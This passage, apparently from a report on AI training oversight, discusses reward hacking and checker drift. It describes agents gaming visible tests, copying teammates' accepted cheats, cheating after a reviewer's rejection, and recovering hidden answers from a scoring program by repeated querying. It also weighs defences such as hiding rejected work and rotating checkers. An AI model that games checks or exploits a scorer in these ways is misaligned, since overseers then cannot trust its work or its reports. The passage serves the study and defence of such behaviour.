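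The highest of these rates is nearly 80 times the lowest. Developers of all these models probably rely heavily on automated scoring in training, so the low rates suggest that they can limit drift. The comparison can't show how, because the models differ in many other ways. The tracker also counts only the cheating it detects. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which should at least make it harder for a model to learn what the tracker misses.

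Agents can drift without further training by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new task with no examples shown: 70% did, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

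Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents cheated. An overseer that posts its rejections where other agents can read them may show them how to cheat. A more capable reviewer would catch more cheats, but hiding rejected work from the other agents might help as much, and a simple program can do that.

Drift is a problem for any fixed checker, including one as capable as the system. Developers who train against a frontier model's verdicts will reward whatever that model wrongly accepts, and the same would happen with a monitor that reads activations. A formal proof checker leaves less room for drift, because it accepts a proof that fails to establish the intended theorem only if the checker has a bug, the proof uses an extra axiom, or the formal statement misstates the theorem. Drift is therefore a reason for developers to change their checkers and to keep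 some of them out of training.

A weak checker that the system has never trained against may reveal more than a strong checker that it has trained against. Developers have to use the weak checker sparingly, though. In Anthropic's study of weak-to-strong supervision, for example, the agents recovered hidden answers from a scoring program by sending it enough requests.
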